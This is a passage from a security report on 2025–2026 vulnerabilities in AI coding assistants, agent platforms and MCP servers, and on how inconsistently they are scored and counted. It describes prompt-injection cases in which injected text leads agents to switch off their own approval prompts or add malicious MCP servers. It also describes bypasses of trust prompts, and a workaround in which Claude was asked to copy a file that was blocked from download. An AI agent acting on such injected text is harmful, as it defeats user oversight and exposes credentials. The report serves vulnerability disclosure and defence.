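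These rules will probably favour some AI products over others. GPU drivers have privileged access to computing resources, and government computers use them, so their flaws should qualify. An agent platform that runs commands on its user's machine also seems to fit the definition of critical software, but NIST's analysts would have to recognise it as such. A small MCP server that no federal agency uses is less likely to qualify. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will do so as resources allow.

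eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) warns that with fewer scores from the NVD, users depend more on the issuers' data, which can vary in quality. NIST says an NVD analyst who notices an unsupported score may still provide another, but there will be fewer second opinions like the one that moved CVE-2021-47732 from high to medium. This is a particular loss for vulnerabilities in AI agents, because a second scorer would often have good reason to disagree with the first.

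The new priorities could also bias later statistics. NIST aims to enrich a CVE within one business day of its entry in CISA's catalogue. If the issuer gives no score to a flaw in an obscure agent platform, the NVD may not add one until attackers have used the flaw. The NVD scores for such products would then mostly cover flaws that attackers chose, and their average would poorly represent the rest.

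## What goes wrong in AI coding tools, and how severe is it?

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer work on a programmer's own machine, where they read, write and often run code. The machine usually holds passwords and access keys for other systems. Programmers routinely download projects that strangers wrote, and the tools read the files in them. An attacker who controls one of those files may be able to influence the tool, which can run commands and reach the keys.

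Code editors had part of this problem before AI. The cloud security company Wiz points out in *MCP Auto-Execution* that anyone who opens a project folder in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) implicitly trusts dozens of configuration files. Most of these files only describe preferences, but a file that lists MCP servers contains the commands for starting them, so a tool that acts on the file runs whatever commands the file's author wrote.

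Vendors try to limit the danger by asking the user for confirmation. A trust prompt appears when the user opens an unfamiliar folder, and an approval prompt appears before the agent runs a command or changes a sensitive file. The flaws that recur in the advisories let an attacker bypass these prompts.

### Code that runs before the user trusts a folder

Claude Code provides the most detailed examples. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) examines the settings file that a project can include to give every team member who downloads it the same configuration. This saves teams work, but anyone who can change the project's files can also change the settings.

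The two researchers, from the security company Check Point, started with "hooks", which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as tidying a file after each edit. They added a harmless hook that opened the calculator. The trust prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected a second prompt before the hook ran. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the first one. Anthropic responded by making the warning clearer.

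They then found a flaw that didn't require the user to accept anything (CVE-2025-59536). A project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers in advance, and Claude Code ran the servers' start-up commands before the user answered the trust prompt. The victim only had to start Claude Code in the attacker's folder, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536*. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

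The settings file could also change the web address where Claude Code sent its requests (CVE-2026-21852). Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust prompt, and every request included the user's API key, which gives access to Anthropic's models and determines who pays. Since version 2.0.65, Claude Code waits for the user to agree before sending any requests.

According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, an attacker can get such a file onto a programmer's machine by publishing a useful-looking project, hiding the file among other proposed changes to a real project, or taking over a colleague's account. Reviewers tend to overlook settings files because they regard them as background information rather than code.

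Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Claude Code used Git to inspect a project before displaying the trust prompt. A project's Git configuration can name a program for Git to run, so the inspection could start an attacker's program. Version 2.0.34 stopped running the Git command responsible, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, and exploited one of them. Anthropic had fixed these flaws, along with two more in the project settings, by version 2.0.71 in December 2025.

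Other researchers reported that Claude Code could run a project's code when it checked the version of Yarn, a package manager, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a project could put the user into a permissive mode without the trust prompt appearing. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) lists that flaw, CVE-2026-33068, as high severity.

None of these flaws depends on a language model. Nizry notes that the Git command behind his first finding had already caused the same problem in VS Code (CVE-2021-43891) and in JetBrains' editors (CVE-2022-24346). A tool gathers information about a project when it starts, and each file it reads or outside program it runs gives an attacker another opportunity. Fixing one leaves the others open, so a single design mistake can lead to a series of advisories as researchers find each one.

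Amazon Q Developer had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-12957, which Wiz reported and Amazon disclosed in June 2026. The tool loaded MCP servers from a project's files and started them automatically. The possible damage depended on the programmer's cloud permissions, according to The Hacker News (2026). With enough access, an attacker could set up a lasting back door in the company's cloud account or move towards its live systems.

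### Gaps in command approval

After the user has trusted a folder, the approval prompt is supposed to stop the agent from doing something harmful. Approving every command would be tedious, so the tools run some commands that their developers consider safe without a prompt. If a tool wrongly classifies a harmful command as safe, that command can run without the user's approval.

CVE-2025-54795 was a mistake of this kind. Claude Code misread some commands that used "echo", which normally just prints text, so an attacker could run an untrusted command without an approval prompt. OSV's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) rates the flaw as high severity and lists 1.0.20 as the fixed version. Another entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* describes an overly broad list of pre-approved commands that let the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking.

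To exploit either flaw reliably, an attacker had to get text into the material the model was reading. Because the model had to act on that text, these two flaws are closer than the start-up flaws to the "in-the-loop" flaws that Ma and colleagues counted.

Approval checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers an MCP server that lets AI assistants run commands in a customer's cloud account. An optional policy blocks chosen operations. AWS disclosed in a July bulletin, *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), that the server could keep running without checking the policy if the policy data failed to load at start-up.

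AWS disclosed two more ordinary mistakes in developer tools over the following weeks. AWS's *CVE-2026-18953* (2026) describes an MCP server for converting old code that could write files outside its own folder. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) describes a plugin for AI security reviews that didn't check who owned the online storage it used. An attacker might therefore have obtained a private copy of the project under review, including any credentials in it.

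### Agents that change their own settings

Many coding agents can edit any file in a project, often including the files that control the agent. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* points out that an agent that can change its own security settings can give an attacker a way to run code. In Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), injected text could lead the agent to edit a settings file and switch itself into "YOLO mode", in which it no longer asked for confirmation. Microsoft fixed this in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*.

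Cursor asked for approval before it changed an existing sensitive file, but not before it created a new one. If a project had no MCP settings file, injected text could lead the agent to create one that listed a malicious server (CVE-2025-54135). SecurityWeek reports that Cursor ran suggested entries in this file before the user had accepted them. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for problems like these across AI coding tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he found more than 30 flaws in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. He called the results "IDEsaster", after the integrated development environments (IDEs) that many programmers work in.

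Marzouk combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editors. A setting that names a program to run is reasonable when only the programmer can change it, but dangerous when an agent can too, especially an agent that reads text written by strangers. Many competing products have the same kinds of features, which helps explain why similar flaws appear in them.

### Connections that change after approval

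Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier did not ask users to approve an MCP server again after its command changed (CVE-2025-54136). An attacker could add a harmless server to a shared project, wait for a colleague to accept it, and then replace its command with a malicious one, which Cursor would run. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project, or another way to write files on the victim's machine, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-54136* (2025). Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

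This flaw is harder for a stranger to exploit than the others, but an attack that uses it can last longer. The malicious command stays in the project's settings, so it can run again the next time the victim opens the project.

### How well the scores match the damage

The main cases differ in what an attacker needs, and some have two quite different scores.

| Flaw | Tool | What the attacker needs | CVSS score | Fixed in |
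| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | The user starts the tool in the attacker's folder | 8.7 (version 4.0), 8.8 (version 3) | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | The same | 5.3 from GitHub, 7.5 from the NVD | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2025-54795 | Claude Code | The model reads the attacker's text | High | 1.0.20 |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | The agent reads the attacker's text, and the project has no MCP settings file | 8.6 from GitHub, 9.8 from the NVD | 1.3.9 |
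| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor | Write access to a shared project or the victim's files | 7.2 from GitHub, 8.8 from the NVD | 1.3 |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | The agent reads the attacker's text, and the user takes some action | 7.8 from Microsoft | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 |
| CVE-2026-12957 | Amazon Q Developer | The user opens and trusts the attacker's folder | 8.5 (version 4.0), 7.8 (version 3) | Language Servers for AWS 1.65.0 |

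INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the paired scores for the first Claude Code flaw in *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and those for Amazon Q in *CVE-2026-12957* (2026).

Six of these seven flaws could let an attacker run commands on the programmer's machine, yet their severity scores range from 7.2 to 9.8. Some of the variation is justified, because an attacker who first needs write access to a company's project has a harder task than one who only has to publish a file. The rest comes from the judgement calls that make agents hard to score.

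For CVE-2025-54135, GitHub decided that the attack was complex, that the attacker needed a basic account and that the damage crossed a security boundary. The NVD decided the opposite on all three points, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), and arrived at a critical 9.8. (Even GitHub's 8.6 is slightly off, since its own ratings come to 8.5 under the formula.)

Microsoft's scores for Copilot are no more consistent. It classed CVE-2025-53773 as a local attack, which gave it a score of 7.8 (STAR Labs, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio*, 2025). A few months later it classed another flaw in Copilot and VS Code, CVE-2025-64660, as a network attack and scored it 8.0 (STAR Labs, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code*, 2025). The earlier flaw would have scored 8.8 if Microsoft had also classed it as a network attack, so a half-point difference between two coding tools means very little.

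#### The stolen API key

CVE-2026-21852 is a better test of whether scores track consequences, because Donenfeld and Vanunu investigated what an attacker could do with a stolen key. The attacker could run up charges on the victim's account. But several programmers' keys can belong to one "workspace" on Anthropic's servers, and the files stored there belong to the workspace, not to any single key.

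The researchers tested this in a workspace with two keys. Anthropic's system blocked them from downloading a file that a user had uploaded but allowed downloads of files Claude had created, so they asked Claude to copy the uploaded file and downloaded the copy. They concluded that a stolen key gives an attacker full read and write access to the workspace, including other team members' files. The attacker could also delete files or use up the team's credits.

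GitHub scored this flaw 5.3, or medium. It rated the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, and the damage to other systems as none, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026). The NVD scored the flaw 7.5, or high. It rated the damage to confidentiality as high and the damage to integrity and availability as none, and it judged that an attack required no action by a user.

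Disagreement about the value of a stolen key accounts for only 0.2 points of the 2.2-point gap. GitHub used CVSS version 4.0, and the NVD used version 3.1. Under the version 3.1 formula, GitHub's ratings would give a score of 6.3. Replacing its damage ratings with the NVD's raises the score to 6.5. The remaining point, from 6.5 to 7.5, comes from the NVD's rating for user interaction.

Neither score reflects what the researchers found in the workspace. If a scorer treated the workspace as a separate system and rated all three kinds of damage as high, the version 3.1 score would be 9.6 for an attack that requires user interaction. That would be too high for a hobbyist with an empty workspace and a small spending limit, but base scores assume a reasonable worst case. GitHub's low rating for confidentiality is hard to defend on that basis, because FIRST's definition of high confidentiality damage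 includes the theft of an administrator's password.

Of the two Claude Code flaws, CVE-2025-59536 deserves the higher score because it let an attacker run commands on a programmer's machine, which usually makes it possible to steal the API key as well. But the gap between the scores is too large. A company that repairs only high and critical flaws would have fixed the one scored 8.7 and ignored the one scored 5.3, even though both attacks began when a programmer started Claude Code in the wrong folder.

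When NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) first appeared on 21 January 2026, such a company would have found only GitHub's severity score of 5.3. The NVD had added its own score by 2 February, but under the rules it has used since April, a similar flaw might keep a 5.3 from GitHub as its only score.

Most users were probably safe by then, because Anthropic had implemented the fix on 28 December 2025, 24 days before it published the record, and Claude Code normally updates itself. The flaw still counts towards the total for 2026.

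Keys like this one are valuable to criminals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that a group they call UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The group's malware also plants or alters files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. The article doesn't link the group to any of the seven flaws in the table.

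### What vendors leave to the user

Each vendor has to decide how much of the danger is the user's responsibility. Amazon and Wiz described the Amazon Q flaw differently on this point. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) emphasises that the user has to trust the folder when prompted, while Wiz reported that the MCP servers started without a separate request for consent.

Both descriptions can be true, because a programmer may trust a folder so they can read and edit its code, without realising that this would also start programs. Amazon's fix supports Wiz's view that the general prompt was not enough. According to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*, the tool now requires explicit approval before an MCP server starts and gives the servers access to fewer environment variables, which often contain credentials.

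Anthropic's fix for hooks left more to the user. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its trust prompt didn't properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code run files without further confirmation. It responded by rewriting the warning. Users now know more about what they are accepting, but they still have to judge whether a stranger's project is safe, often before they have read it. Anthropic told Check Point that it was also planning more detailed controls.

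GitHub also relies on users to pay attention. Its researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot Chat in VS Code with several models. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, resisted best, but he could still trick it reliably. Stepankin concluded that "for now, we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model", according to The Stack. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow for people who use an agent so that they don't have to watch every step.

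GitHub's view of the user's role may also affect what it treats as a vulnerability. Researchers reported that prompt injection could make its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, download and run malware without approval. GitHub confirmed the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", according to sarelta's *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, a summary on a news aggregator. GitHub said it might make the feature stricter in the future. A vendor that takes this position has little reason to publish an advisory, even if it later changes the product.

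### Why counts per tool mislead

Expel tracks 50 CVEs for Anthropic's Claude products and attributes the exposure entirely to agentic tools such as Claude Code. Its detailed table covers ten AI products but not Cursor or GitHub Copilot, so the count can't show whether Claude Code is less safe than its rivals. Nizry reports that Claude Code has more than 10 million downloads a week, which also makes it an attractive subject for researchers.

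The tools would be hard to compare even if there were a figure for each one, because vendors differ in what they publish. Anthropic issued an advisory for the unclear wording of its trust prompt, but a company that quietly improved the wording would have had no entry. Anthropic also published CVE-2025-54795 after forcing users off the affected versions, when users no longer needed to act.

The same discoveries also produce different totals depending on what people count. The three flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported led to three advisories but only two CVE numbers, because the hooks warning has only a GitHub advisory number. Of the more than 30 flaws Marzouk found, only 24 had CVE numbers when The Hacker News reported on them. A single number, CVE-2026-12957, covers Amazon Q's plugins for four editors because all four shared the same faulty component. GitLab's list of Claude Code advisories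 contains two entries with the same title and description, about websites that could connect to the tool without permission.

Suppose two vendors each fix 40 flaws in a year. One publishes a CVE record for every flaw. The other publishes CVE records for only the eight flaws that outside researchers plan to write about, and includes the other 32 fixes in routine updates. A chart of CVEs would make the first product look five times as dangerous as the second. The chart would look the same if the second vendor had fixed 80 flaws and still published only eight records.

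The first vendor's customers are better off in one respect, because they can find out which versions to avoid. If buyers count a long list of CVEs against a product, they give vendors a reason to publish less. A fairer comparison would have the same people test every tool in the same way. Marzouk's research came closer to this than any vendor's list does, and found attack methods that worked on every AI editor he tested.

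## What goes wrong in agent platforms and AI servers, and how severe is it?

AI coding tools run on one programmer's machine, so an attacker usually has to get that programmer or the agent to open a file or read some text. Agent platforms mostly run on servers that many people use through a web page, so an attacker who knows of a flaw can often exploit it by sending a request straight to the server.

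Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 782 AI flaws in 2026, about half of them in agent orchestration frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise. People use these frameworks to build agents by connecting ready-made steps on a screen. Some of those steps run code, and attackers reach them through prompt injection or by submitting a specially written workflow file, according to Help Net Security.

Another 212 flaws were in inference and serving software, such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, which runs models or passes requests to them. Nearly a quarter of these flaws, or about 50, involved server-side request forgery or interfaces that don't require a login, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets the server to contact an address the attacker chooses. The server is often inside a company's firewall, so it can reach internal systems that would refuse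 a connection from outside. GTIG warns that attackers can also use up the server's GPU time or copy the model.

A missing login doesn't count as a flaw when it is a design choice. Ollama has no built-in login. By default it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and anyone who shares it over a network is supposed to put another server in front of it to check users. Many people skip that step. Girnus and colleagues scanned the internet between September and mid-December 2025 and confirmed more than 113,000 reachable Ollama servers, most of them running old versions. Strangers could use these servers for free, and on many of them they could also replace the model or change its standing instructions. The missing logins add nothing to the CVE count, while a single forgotten login check in Langflow adds one.

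### Why a missing login check can give away the server

Many agent platforms let members run programs on the server, so a stranger who gets past the login can run them too. On an ordinary website, the same stranger could do things like read an account page or post a comment.

Every block in a Langflow workflow contains Python code that users can edit. Langflow runs this code on the server without a sandbox to limit what it can access. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature". Only the login prevents a stranger from taking control of the server.

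Sunkavally, who works for the security company Horizon3, doubts four earlier Langflow CVEs because they seem exploitable only if the attacker already has a password or the owner has turned off the login. Anyone with a password can run code anyway, so on this view the four CVEs describe Langflow working as intended. The objection is weaker for servers whose owners never set up a login. A later account on HackerNoon reports that Langflow's default settings let any visitor get administrator access automatically.

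### Running a stranger's code

CVE-2025-3248 let attackers run commands on a Langflow server without logging in. One of Langflow's interfaces checked whether Python code was valid, but didn't check who had sent it. The check wasn't supposed to run the code, but Python evaluates some parts of a function as soon as it reads the definition, so an attacker could run commands by putting them in those parts. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives the flaw a critical score of 9.8 and lists the weakness as missing authentication.

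Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login. Sunkavally points out that an ordinary user could still gain administrator powers through the interface, but such users already had other ways to do that in Langflow.

Getting a CVE number for the Langflow flaw took longer than writing the fix. Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025, and the developers added a fix to Langflow's public code 11 days later. Horizon3 asked MITRE for a number on 10 March and still had none after 23 days, so it asked VulnCheck, which assigned one the next day. Langflow didn't release the fix until version 1.3.0 on 31 March, so for almost four weeks, anyone who read the public code could have learned about the flaw from the fix before most users could install it.

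A year later, another researcher looked for other places where Langflow ran code from outside and found CVE-2026-33017. Langflow users can publish a workflow, such as a chatbot, so that anyone with the link can use it without logging in. The interface for public workflows should have run only the version stored on the server, but it also accepted a replacement from the caller, including new Python code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). An attacker needed the identifier of a public workflow, which people often reveal when they share a chatbot link. The researcher's account on HackerNoon describes six test attacks, all of which succeeded.

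Langflow's developers couldn't reuse the earlier fix, a login requirement, because it would have broken every public chatbot. The researcher argued that the interface had to stop accepting workflows from callers. The developers added a fix on 10 March 2026 but closed the security advisory without publishing it, which might have kept the flaw out of the CVE count. They published it on 16 March, after the researcher explained that users get no automatic alert about a flaw without a CVE number.

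Users still can't easily tell which version is safe. The CVE record gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. The NVD's page lists 1.8.2 as vulnerable, but the NVD product data in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) treats 1.8.2 as safe. Two security scanners could therefore report different results for the same server. Upgrading to 1.9.0 is the cautious choice.

Flowise, another visual tool for building agents, ran text as code when it should have treated it as data. When users entered the settings for connecting to an MCP server, Flowise converted the text to a standard format by running it as JavaScript without checking it first, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025). The code ran with the full privileges of the Flowise program, so it could read files and start other programs. Flowise fixed this in version 3.0.6. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0.

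The workflow tool n8n also had a flaw with a score of 10.0, CVE-2026-21858. It let an attacker without a login read files on the server through certain workflows that start with a web form. In some installations, those files contained enough information for the attacker to forge an administrator's session and then run commands. n8n fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0.

### Stolen tokens and keys

Keeping a server off the internet doesn't always protect it. In OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253, a web link could make the interface send the user's access token to an attacker. The attack works even when OpenClaw is set to accept connections only from the user's own computer, because their browser is on that computer and makes the connection itself, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026).

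Kaspersky expects an attacker with the token to take over the machine only in certain configurations. The GitHub advisory that OSV copies is more pessimistic. According to it, the token also lets an attacker change the configuration, including the sandbox and the rules about which tools the agent may use. Its assessment is more convincing, since restrictions offer little protection if the attacker can remove them. Since version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw has asked the user to confirm a new server address before connecting. The flaw has a score of 8.8, which would be 9.8 if the attack didn't require the user to open a link.

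LiteLLM is a gateway that receives requests from a company's programs and forwards them to OpenAI or other model providers. Many people have keys to LiteLLM, which holds the company's keys to the providers.

CVE-2026-42208 was a SQL injection flaw, one of the oldest kinds of flaw in web software, in the code LiteLLM uses to check users' keys. LiteLLM inserted whatever the caller sent as a key into the text of a database query, so an attacker could send part of a query instead. The attacker didn't need an account, because the check has to process input from people who haven't logged in yet. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an attacker could read the database, and perhaps change it, and so gain access to the credentials that LiteLLM manages.

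OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) scores this flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0. Dholakia and Jaffer write in *Security Update* that the company learned of it through its bug bounty programme and fixed it in version 1.83.7.

The second LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, required a valid key but gave more direct control. LiteLLM let users test an MCP server before saving its settings, and if those settings included a command for starting the server, LiteLLM ran it on its own machine. Even a key with few privileges was enough, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-42271*.

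LiteLLM already let only administrators save these settings, but other users could still test them, and the test could run the same command. Version 1.83.7 restricts testing to administrators too, according to GCVE's *GHSA-v4p8-mg3p-g94g* (2026).

Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had both flaws. If an attacker could obtain a working key through the first, they could use that key to take control of the machine through the second. Neither flaw's score reflects this combination.

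### Crossing between tenants

Dify, a platform for building AI applications, can serve several customers or departments ("tenants") from one installation. Each tenant has its own workspace and shouldn't be able to see the others' data. CVE-2026-41948 weakened that separation. According to Kaspersky, Dify didn't properly check a web path before passing it to an internal service, so a logged-in user could write a path that led outside their own tenant.

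The user might then reach internal interfaces or break the isolation between workspaces. Kaspersky considers this especially risky in companies, where Dify's internal services tend to have high privileges. A server with only one tenant holds no other customer's data, but its internal interfaces could still be exposed.

Kaspersky gives no score for this flaw, and scorers could easily disagree about one. Suppose a logged-in user can read other tenants' data over the network but can't change or delete anything. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, that flaw scores 6.5 (medium) if the scorer considers the tenants part of one system, and 7.7 (high) if the scorer thinks the attack crosses a security boundary.

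### How severe the main flaws are

| Flaw | Product | What the attacker needs | CVSS score | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | Langflow | Network access | 9.8 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Langflow | Network access and the identifier of a public workflow | 9.3 (version 4.0), 9.8 (version 3.1) | 1.9.0, or 1.8.2 in some data |
| CVE-2025-59528 | Flowise | An access token, according to the advisory | 10.0 | 3.0.6 |
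| CVE-2026-21858 | n8n | Network access and a suitable form workflow | 10.0 | 1.121.0 |
| CVE-2026-25253 | OpenClaw | The user opens a link | 8.8 | 2026.1.29 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM | Network access | 9.3 (version 4.0), 9.8 (version 3.1) | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | Any valid key | 8.7 (version 4.0), 8.8 or 9.9 (version 3.1) | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-41948 | Dify | An account | Not given by Kaspersky | Not given by Kaspersky |

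These flaws are among the worst in agent platforms, so they aren't typical. They score higher than the main flaws in coding tools, mostly because an attacker can reach a server over the network and often needs no help from a user.

The Flowise vulnerability's score of 10.0 doesn't match Flowise's own description of the attack. The score means that the attacker needs no privileges, but according to the advisory text in Corgea's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability*, the attacker needs an API token. An owner needs to know whether strangers can attack or only people with a token, but requiring basic access only lowers the CVSS score to 9.9, because the scorer also decided that the damage crosses a security boundary.

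The boundary decision accounts for a much larger gap in the scores for CVE-2026-42271. GitLab lists a critical score of 9.9, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives a high score of 8.8. The two scorers differ only on whether the damage crosses a boundary. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0. A count of critical flaws in AI servers could include or omit this flaw, depending on which database the analyst uses.

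### Is the Model Context Protocol to blame?

Girnus and colleagues report that MCP servers went from no CVEs in 2024 to 95 in 2025, and that more than 60% of the flaws in these servers were injections. That percentage may be based on very few cases, because only about 11% of the records in their full collection had a CWE code. At that rate, about 11 of the 102 MCP records would have one, and 60% of those would be about seven flaws.

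Girnus and colleagues attribute the problem to MCP itself, which they think creates a risk of command injection "by design". Two features support this view. First, an agent writes the input for the tools it uses, and it may have just read a stranger's instructions, so that input can't be assumed safe. Second, MCP has a local mode in which a settings file supplies the command that starts a server.

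Claude Code, Cursor, Amazon Q Developer and LiteLLM all had flaws that let the wrong person supply that command. The design probably makes such mistakes easy to make, since four separate companies made similar ones.

But the protocol doesn't force a product to accept commands from anyone. LiteLLM already had the right rule for saving settings and only had to apply it to the test too. The Flowise flaw had even less to do with the protocol, because MCP doesn't require a program to run its settings as JavaScript. Girnus and colleagues recommend that MCP servers accept only approved inputs, which developers can do without changing the protocol.

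Girnus and colleagues' own survey also suggests that people set up MCP servers in a hurry. They found 1,467 servers exposed to the internet, nearly three times as many as in their first search. Of these, 1,227 (84%) still used a connection method that MCP's designers had told developers to abandon. They suspect that organisations copied old tutorials or demonstration code straight into live systems.

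They also examined 19,000 open-source MCP projects and estimated that between 4 and 20% had exploitable flaws. If the protocol made such flaws unavoidable, the share should be much higher, though their analysis could have missed some. Even 4% would be 760 projects, eight times the number of MCP CVEs in 2025. Many of these projects may have few or no users, but the CVE count clearly covers only a small part of the flaws in MCP servers.

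AI-written code may be one reason for the flaws. Girnus and colleagues estimated that at least 20% of the projects contained AI-generated code, and they found clear signs of it in 42.6% of the flaws they classified. They conclude that AI coding assistants are introducing vulnerabilities when nobody reviews their work properly. The two percentages don't establish this, because one is a share of projects and the other a share of flaws. The true share of projects could also be higher than 20%, and a few AI-written projects with many flaws each could explain why the share of flaws is larger.

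Most flaws in MCP servers seem to come from hurried development, but their severity has more to do with the servers' design. Developers forget permission checks in all kinds of software, but in a program designed to start other programs, a missing check can let an attacker run commands.

The owner of a harmless MCP server can later release a malicious update, or an attacker can tamper with one of its components, so careful programming doesn't remove every danger. Google Cloud therefore recommends that companies treat MCP servers as untrusted parts of their supply chain. It also suggests giving agents short-lived access tokens that work only for the current task, so that an attacker who takes over an agent can't move on to other projects.

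### What is new about these flaws

None of the eight flaws in the table depends on a language model's behaviour, so an attacker could have used them even with the model disconnected. Most are common web flaws that developers already know how to fix.

The difference is what the attacker can reach afterwards. According to the account on HackerNoon, an intruder on a Langflow server can read database passwords, cloud credentials, and the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers. GTIG warns that a company's AI gateway can also expose the prompts that pass through it, which may contain personal data or private source code.

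Companies have long had build servers, which compile and test programmers' code. Like agent platforms, these servers run submitted programs and hold passwords for other systems. Agents also have the authority to act on someone's behalf, for example by sending messages or changing files. An attacker who edits a stored workflow can make a company's agent do harm later, using access the company gave it. Kaspersky similarly attributes part of the risk from OpenClaw to the agent's high privileges.

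Scorers rate damage to other systems inconsistently under CVSS version 4.0. GitHub rated that damage as none for LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, even though the database led to credentials for other services. If it had rated all of that damage as high, the flaw would have scored 10.0 instead of 9.3. For the second LiteLLM flaw, GitHub rated the loss of confidentiality in other systems as high. For the 2026 Langflow flaw, it rated all damage to other systems as low.

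Stolen keys also make these attacks harder to recover from, because an upgrade closes the flaw but doesn't cancel keys that an attacker has already copied. After a break-in, the owner has to replace every key on the server and check the stored workflows for changes. Sunkavally advises caution about exposing any recently developed AI tool to the internet. If a company must, he suggests putting the tool on an isolated network or behind the company's own login system, which would also block strangers from any interface later found to lack a login check.

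## How many AI vulnerabilities do attackers use?

There is evidence of real attacks for only a small fraction of the recorded flaws in AI software. Published counts range from "a handful" to about 50, mainly because the people counting accept different kinds of evidence.

Garrity reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and that 28 of them (5.7%) were in AI products. The list combines reports from many organisations with VulnCheck's own observations. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and it saw attackers use 10 of the 28 AI flaws on them. The full version of Garrity's report names 18 affected products, including Langflow, Flowise, n8n, LiteLLM, Ollama, OpenClaw and Dify.

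Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has confirmed attacks on only a handful of the 2,076 AI-related flaws it tracked between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it has also not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. GTIG's report on 2025, published by Google Cloud, defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers use before a patch is public, so an attack a few hours after the patch doesn't count, even if few people have had time to install it.

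Expel found "exploit evidence" for about 53 (4.2%) of the more than 1,250 AI CVEs it tracks. But that evidence includes published demonstration code and EPSS scores, which are forecasts of exploitation. For CVE-2026-21852, the Claude Code flaw that exposed API keys, Expel cites a demonstration on GitHub and an EPSS score of 23%, neither of which shows that anyone has used the flaw to attack a user.

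| Whose count | AI flaws | Period | Evidence that qualifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTIG | "A handful" | January 2025 to August 2026 | Attacks that GTIG regards as confirmed |
| VulnCheck | 28 | Added to its list in the first half of 2026 | Attacks reported by others or seen on its decoys |
| Expel | About 53 | All years | Attacks, demonstration code or EPSS scores |

All three counts could be accurate by their own definitions, but Expel's 4.2% may mostly reflect how many flaws it chose to write about. For nine of the ten products it describes in detail, exactly three flaws have exploit evidence, and Expel describes exactly three flaws. For the tenth, Langflow, both numbers are six. Those 33 flaws are 4.3% of the ten products' 770 CVEs, which is close to the 4.2%.

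### The attacks on Langflow

Attacks on Langflow are the best documented of those on any AI product. CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in its interface for public workflows, lets an attacker run code on the server with a single web request, without logging in. The cloud security company Sysdig saw the first attempts within 20 hours of the advisory, which it dates to 17 March 2026. Nobody had published exploit code yet. The attackers worked out the attack from the advisory's description, scanned the internet for vulnerable servers and stole keys from them.

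Attackers may have had more than 20 hours to prepare, because Langflow's developers had added the fix to their public code a week before the advisory. But the advisory was the first warning for most owners, who had less than a day to act on it.

VPNCentral's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes a longer attack that Sysdig observed. The attacker used the same flaw to read the Langflow program's AWS credentials, checked that they worked, and then used them to query the victim's cloud storage, servers, logs and access permissions.

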